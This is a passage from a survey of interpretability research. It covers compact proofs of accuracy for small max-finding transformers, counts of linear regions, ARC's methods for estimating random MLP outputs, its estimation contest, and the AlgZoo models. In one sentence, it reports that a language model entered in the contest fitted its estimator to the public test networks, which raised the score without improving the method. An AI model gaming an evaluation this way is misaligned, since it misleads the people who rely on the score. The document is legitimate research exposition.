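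A reader of the VPD announcement raised the more basic objection that the method looks for parts that matter on only a few tokens, while the most important circuits may be active on many. The authors replied that VPD had found the parts used for attending to recent tokens, and that these parts matter on almost every token. They conceded that the method would have trouble separating several circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token.

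## Proofs and estimates as tests of understanding in very small networks

Nobody can calculate a network's output from the graphs in the previous section. A stricter test of an explanation is whether it lets us establish how often the network gets its task right with less work than running it on every possible input.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied this test to 151 transformers trained from different random starting points to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one attention head, no MLP and a residual stream of 32 dimensions. With only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, they could test every one, and the models were right on 99.92% of them on average.

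In every model, the head attends mainly to large numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so even if the input is 62, 62, 62, 63, the 63 gets about 53% of the attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and the direct path that bypasses the head contributes little.

A proof in this setting consists of a program that reads a model's weights and returns a percentage, and a mathematical argument that this percentage cannot exceed the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The argument is short, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

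### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

The longest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs. It needs no understanding and gives the exact accuracy.

A much shorter proof uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. A mixture of smaller numbers therefore can't push the model further towards a wrong answer than the worst of them would if it filled all their places. So the proof only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the maximum, the last number in the sequence and one other. If the model is right on every such sequence that can be built from the numbers in an input, it is right on that input too. This leaves at most 64³, or about 262,000, combinations, and the program assumes the least favourable order for each.

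Gross and colleagues shorten the proof further by not checking every combination of three numbers. They can do this because the head gives very little attention to numbers well below the maximum. A number that is 5 less than the maximum gets about 1/480 as much attention as the maximum does, so the program can treat all such numbers as if they were the most harmful one, which weakens the proven result only slightly.

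Taking worst cases separately can still make a bound too loose to be useful. Suppose one part of a model adds k to a score and another subtracts k, where k depends on the input and lies between −10 and 10. The total is always 0, but the two worst cases add up to −20. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the average effect of one part into the other before looking for worst cases. The table shows average results for the 151 models, with operation counts rounded to powers of two.

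| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check pairs | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Check pairs, without moving averages | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Check pairs, with simplified attention and direct path | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same, with the cheapest bounds on what the simplification omits | 2 million | 28.3% |

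The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 percentage points lower. The reduction in computation is larger for longer inputs. For a model that finds the maximum of 20 numbers, testing every input would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The proof based on three-number combinations took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

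Gross and colleagues also count the numbers a proof must take from the model's behaviour because the explanation does not supply them. A proof that runs the model on every input has about a billion of these, one for each of the 64 output scores on each input. A proof that checks combinations of three has about 16,000. Across the 102 kinds of proof they tried, shorter proofs generally left fewer numbers unexplained.

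The guarantee also depended on how well the explanation fitted the model. Some of the short proofs assume that attention depends on a single pattern, the size of the number, and models that fitted this assumption more closely tended to get better guarantees from a proof of the same length. A proof therefore tests how faithful an explanation is, because the program has to allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out. Many circuit tests average the omitted parts instead, which is much more lenient.

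Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying. They connect this to a gap in their understanding of how the head copies 64 different numbers through only 32 dimensions. They also concede that the proofs gave no qualitatively new insight into the models. The proofs did measure how good the existing explanation was.

### Structureless noise

The guarantees are weak largely because the combined effect of small errors is hard to bound. Attention scores in these models come from multiplying four matrices: the embedding of the last number, the query matrix, the key matrix and the embedding of the number the head might attend to. In the model that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the product consists almost entirely of one pattern, which is about 500 times as strong as the next.

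A short proof has to avoid multiplying the four matrices. Instead, the program removes the strongest patterns from each matrix and tries to find a limit on the combined effect of the remainders. The remainders look like random noise, and their actual combined effect changes the difference between two attention scores by less than 1.85. On the same scale, raising a number by 1 raises its score by about 7, so the noise can't make the head give a smaller number a higher score.

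To show this without multiplying the matrices, a program needs a different way to limit the error:

- Multiplying the largest strength found in each remainder gives a limit of about 43. With this limit, we can't rule out that the head prefers a number 6 below the maximum.
- Multiplying the overall sizes of the remainders gives 2,732, which is more than the entire difference in score between 0 and 63. This guarantees nothing.
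- The best method that Gross and colleagues found gives 5.67, but it multiplies some of the matrices together.

Compounding structureless noise is a problem for proofs about networks. The true effect of the noise is small because positive and negative errors mostly cancel, but unless we know why they cancel, a proof has to allow for the case in which they all add up in the same direction. The adversary used in parameter decomposition exploits the same difference between typical and worst-case effects.

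The problem is likely to be much worse in a deep network. The limit of 43 is about 23 times the true effect for a product of only four matrices in one head. If each additional four matrices multiplied the overestimate by 23, the limit for a product of 40 matrices would be about 4 × 10¹³ times the true effect. Real networks may behave better or worse, but Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why noise does not build up across layers. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

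### Counting linear regions

The models that find a maximum have no MLPs. In an MLP with ReLU units, each unit is either on (passing its input along) or off (outputting 0). Once we know which units are on, the rest of the calculation is linear and easy to check exactly. We could therefore prove a claim about the network by checking every combination of on and off units that can occur. The inputs that produce one such combination form a linear region.

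Depth can make the number of regions enormous. Take a layer with two units that computes

2 × ReLU(x) − 4 × ReLU(x − 0.5)

As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so the layer folds the interval in half. Adding a second copy of the layer makes the output rise and fall twice, in four straight pieces. Ten copies use 20 units and produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces. The same 20 units in a single layer could add only one bend each, for at most 21 pieces.

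*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proves a similar result for networks with more inputs. In some networks with two inputs and eight units per layer, each extra layer multiplies the number of regions by at least (8/2)² = 16. Five layers can produce at least 2.4 million regions, while one layer with the same 40 units can produce at most 821.

These counts describe what networks could do with carefully chosen weights, and they are a poor guide to trained networks. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that in a network with random starting weights, the average number of regions crossed by a straight line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. In experiments, the number stayed far below exponential after training. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) reports the same for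 networks trained to memorise data, even though more regions would have helped them.

This doesn't make exact case analysis practical for large networks, because a small number of regions along each line can still add up to a huge total. In a single layer with 256 inputs and 256 units, we can normally choose inputs that give the units' weighted sums any values we like. All 2²⁵⁶ combinations of on and off units can then occur without any help from depth. (Polynomial networks have no such cases, which is one reason researchers can compare them exactly from their weights.)

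### Estimates without guarantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, seeks an accurate estimate without a guarantee. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains that in 2025 it adopted the goal of beating random sampling, which involves running a network on some random inputs and averaging the results. ARC conjectures that for any kind of network, some method that works from the network's structure is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation.

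ARC calls such methods mechanistic. It has no precise definition of the word, but the main rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Under this rule, we can't conclude that a model's average error is low because it was low on 100 random inputs.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, developed such a method for MLPs with random weights. The inputs are independent random numbers from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. One version of the method works as follows:

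1. Record the average of each input and the covariance of each pair, which measures how they vary together. At the start, each average is 0 and each variance is 1, and different inputs have no covariance.
2. At each weight matrix, calculate the averages and covariances of the weighted sums. This step adds no error of its own.
3. At each ReLU, pretend that the weighted sum follows a bell curve with the calculated average and variance. Work out the average and variance of the ReLU's output from that curve.
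4. Multiply the covariance between two different units by the probability that each is on.
5. Repeat for every layer, and read off the averages at the output.

A small example shows where the error comes from. Suppose x and y are two of the random inputs, and a two-layer network computes ReLU(ReLU(x) − ReLU(y)). Each inner ReLU has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34, so their difference has mean 0 and variance 0.68. If the difference followed a bell curve, the final output would have mean 0.33. The true mean is 0.28 because the difference does not follow a bell curve; for example, it is exactly 0 a quarter of the time.

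In a wide network, each unit adds up many contributions, so its distribution is closer to a bell curve and this error is smaller. Wu and colleagues can also track higher cumulants, which measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve, but this takes much more memory and computation. In a layer with 256 units, the third-order cumulants form a table with about 17 million entries.

On networks 256 units wide with two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had about one-thousandth the squared error of sampling for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, their error was 10 to 100 times smaller than sampling's. With eight, the method began to do worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order.

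Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is their width and K is the highest order of cumulant. If K is 3, doubling the depth multiplies this limit by 8, and doubling the width divides it by 8. Their measurements at different depths roughly fit the conjecture. Sampling error doesn't grow with depth in this way, so any given version of the method eventually does worse than sampling if a network gets deeper without getting wider. Wu and colleagues believe a better method could avoid this growth but have not found one.

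The method is most useful for rare events. In one test, the network's last step checked whether a number exceeded 3. The method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. Running that many samples would usually produce no such event, so the estimate would be 0. ARC hopes to eventually estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic, including in situations that no test has produced.

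### A contest to estimate deeper networks

In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) admits that existing methods "break down as the depth grows" and invites outsiders to improve on its method. Contestants receive the weights of random networks and have to estimate the networks' average outputs with limited computation, using any method, including sampling. According to AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, the prizes total $100,000.

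The warm-up round used 8 hidden layers of 256 units. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, Phase 1 used 32 layers of 256 units, and Phase 2, which closed to submissions in October 2026, used 16 layers of 1,024 units. If the conjecture about depth is right and K is 3, the limit on the error was 64 times as large in Phase 1 as in the warm-up, and 512 times smaller in Phase 2 than in Phase 1.

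The Phase 1 networks were difficult for methods that carry statistics from layer to layer. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, a contestant's account of that round, reports that plain sampling with 5,000 inputs scored 4.4 times better than an analytic estimator. The contestant attributes this gap partly to the scoring rule, which determines the value of extra computation.

ARC also encouraged contestants to use language models, partly to see how much progress they could make on a research problem with a clear score. At least one entrant had models do almost all of the research. That entrant had to add safeguards after a model fitted the estimator to the public test networks, which raised the score without improving the method.

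### AlgZoo

All the networks in the contest have random weights. Training changes the weights in ways that make a network good at its task, and a method that treats the weights as random will miss those changes. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than the ordinary method, perhaps because the network became less random as it learned. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes earlier work on rare outputs of trained transformers with one to four layers. In that work, methods that used the network's internals beat plain sampling but did worse than the best methods that didn't use them.

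Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks small enough to study in full. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks on sequences. ARC spent the most time on models that find the position of the second-largest number:

| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Explained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Yes |
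| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly |

These models are recurrent networks, which read a sequence one number at a time and keep a short list of numbers as memory. At each step, the network computes

new memory = ReLU(W × old memory + v × next number)

with the same weights W and v every time. Each step feeds its result into the next one, just as a layer does. Reading ten numbers therefore amounts to running a ten-layer network in which all layers share their weights and each receives one new input. The largest model in the table has 16 units, so it makes 160 on-or-off decisions for every sequence.

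#### Ten parameters

ARC analyzed the smallest model and arrived at a version with simple weights that is always right. The two memory units start at 0. After the network reads the first number, x, they hold ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). After it reads the second number, y, they hold ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x − y). The score for the first position is the first unit minus the second, and the score for the second position is the negative of that. For the sequence 3, 5, the memory goes from (3, 0) to (2, 0). The scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the 3.

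The trained model does nearly the same. The difference between its two scores is a linear function of x and y in each of six regions. In four of them, the sign is always right. The other two contain the line where x equals y, and the answer is right except very close to that line. In these two regions, the coefficients of x and y match in size to within about 1 part in 2,048, which implies an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to estimate it as precisely.

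ARC judges whether an explanation is complete by adding up the coincidences it relies on, measured in bits. A check that had a 1 in 2 chance of coming out as it did counts as one bit, and one that had a 1 in 2,048 chance counts as 11. For the smallest model, 14 checks of signs and sizes add 14 bits, four comparisons between coefficients add 4, and the two close matches add 22. ARC considers the total of 40 bits plausible for the amount of selection that training had to do, so it counts the model as fully understood.

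The same approach would fail for a much deeper network. Each region needs its own check, so the number of bits in the explanation could grow exponentially with depth and exceed the number of bits in the weights. If each of the 432 parameters in the largest model takes 32 bits to store, an explanation that uses even one bit per region would be longer than the weights once there are more than 13,824 regions.

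#### Thirty-two and 432 parameters

ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region of the 32-parameter model. Its estimates of the model's accuracy were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it understands this model more or less fully, but is less certain of that than it is for the smaller model.

In the 432-parameter model, the researchers looked for units with recognisable roles. Two units keep track of the largest number so far:

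new A = ReLU(A + B)

new B = ReLU(next number − A − B)

A holds the previous maximum, and B holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Both start at 0, so the maximum never falls below 0. As the network reads the sequence 3, 5, 4, the pair becomes (0, 3), then (3, 2), then (5, 0). Three other units build on this pair. One computes the maximum so far minus the latest number, and the other two do the same but leave one recent number out of the maximum. Leaving out one number at a time also helped ARC build a network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy, though it uses 22 units instead of 16.

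The other 11 units are unexplained. Most of them have many strong connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained units to those in its handmade network. The descriptions of the five units are also approximate, and the errors matter more for units that depend on several others. ARC could not turn what it knew into a good estimate of the model's accuracy. The five descriptions explain only part of a network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers, although a clear description of five interacting units might count as a success by the standard of many circuit studies.

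ARC would consider matching sampling "a major research breakthrough" for most of the larger AlgZoo models, including this one. It has publicly challenged others to do so for the 432-parameter model. Entries must also work on altered versions of the model, because a single estimate could be close by luck.

A successful method might not produce an explanation that people can follow. ARC wants an algorithm that automatically finds and uses a network's structure, and calls this ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not "interpretability". An accurate estimate would show that the algorithm had captured what matters for the model's average performance, but the algorithm could do this using millions of cumulants that no one can read. Gross and colleagues' proofs have a similar limitation, since a program can use a pattern in the weights that nobody has interpreted.

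#### Using structure from training

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains how ARC hopes to move from random networks to trained ones. The plan is to watch a network during training, record each new piece of structure as it appears, and use the record to correct the estimate. Studying only the finished weights might not be enough, because most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs, and the same could be done to a network's weights.

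ARC has not worked out how to describe such structure or how to use it once someone has pointed it out. The researcher writes that ARC does not fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type". The researcher thinks good examples in simple models would be a major advance and continued failure would be "a huge red flag".
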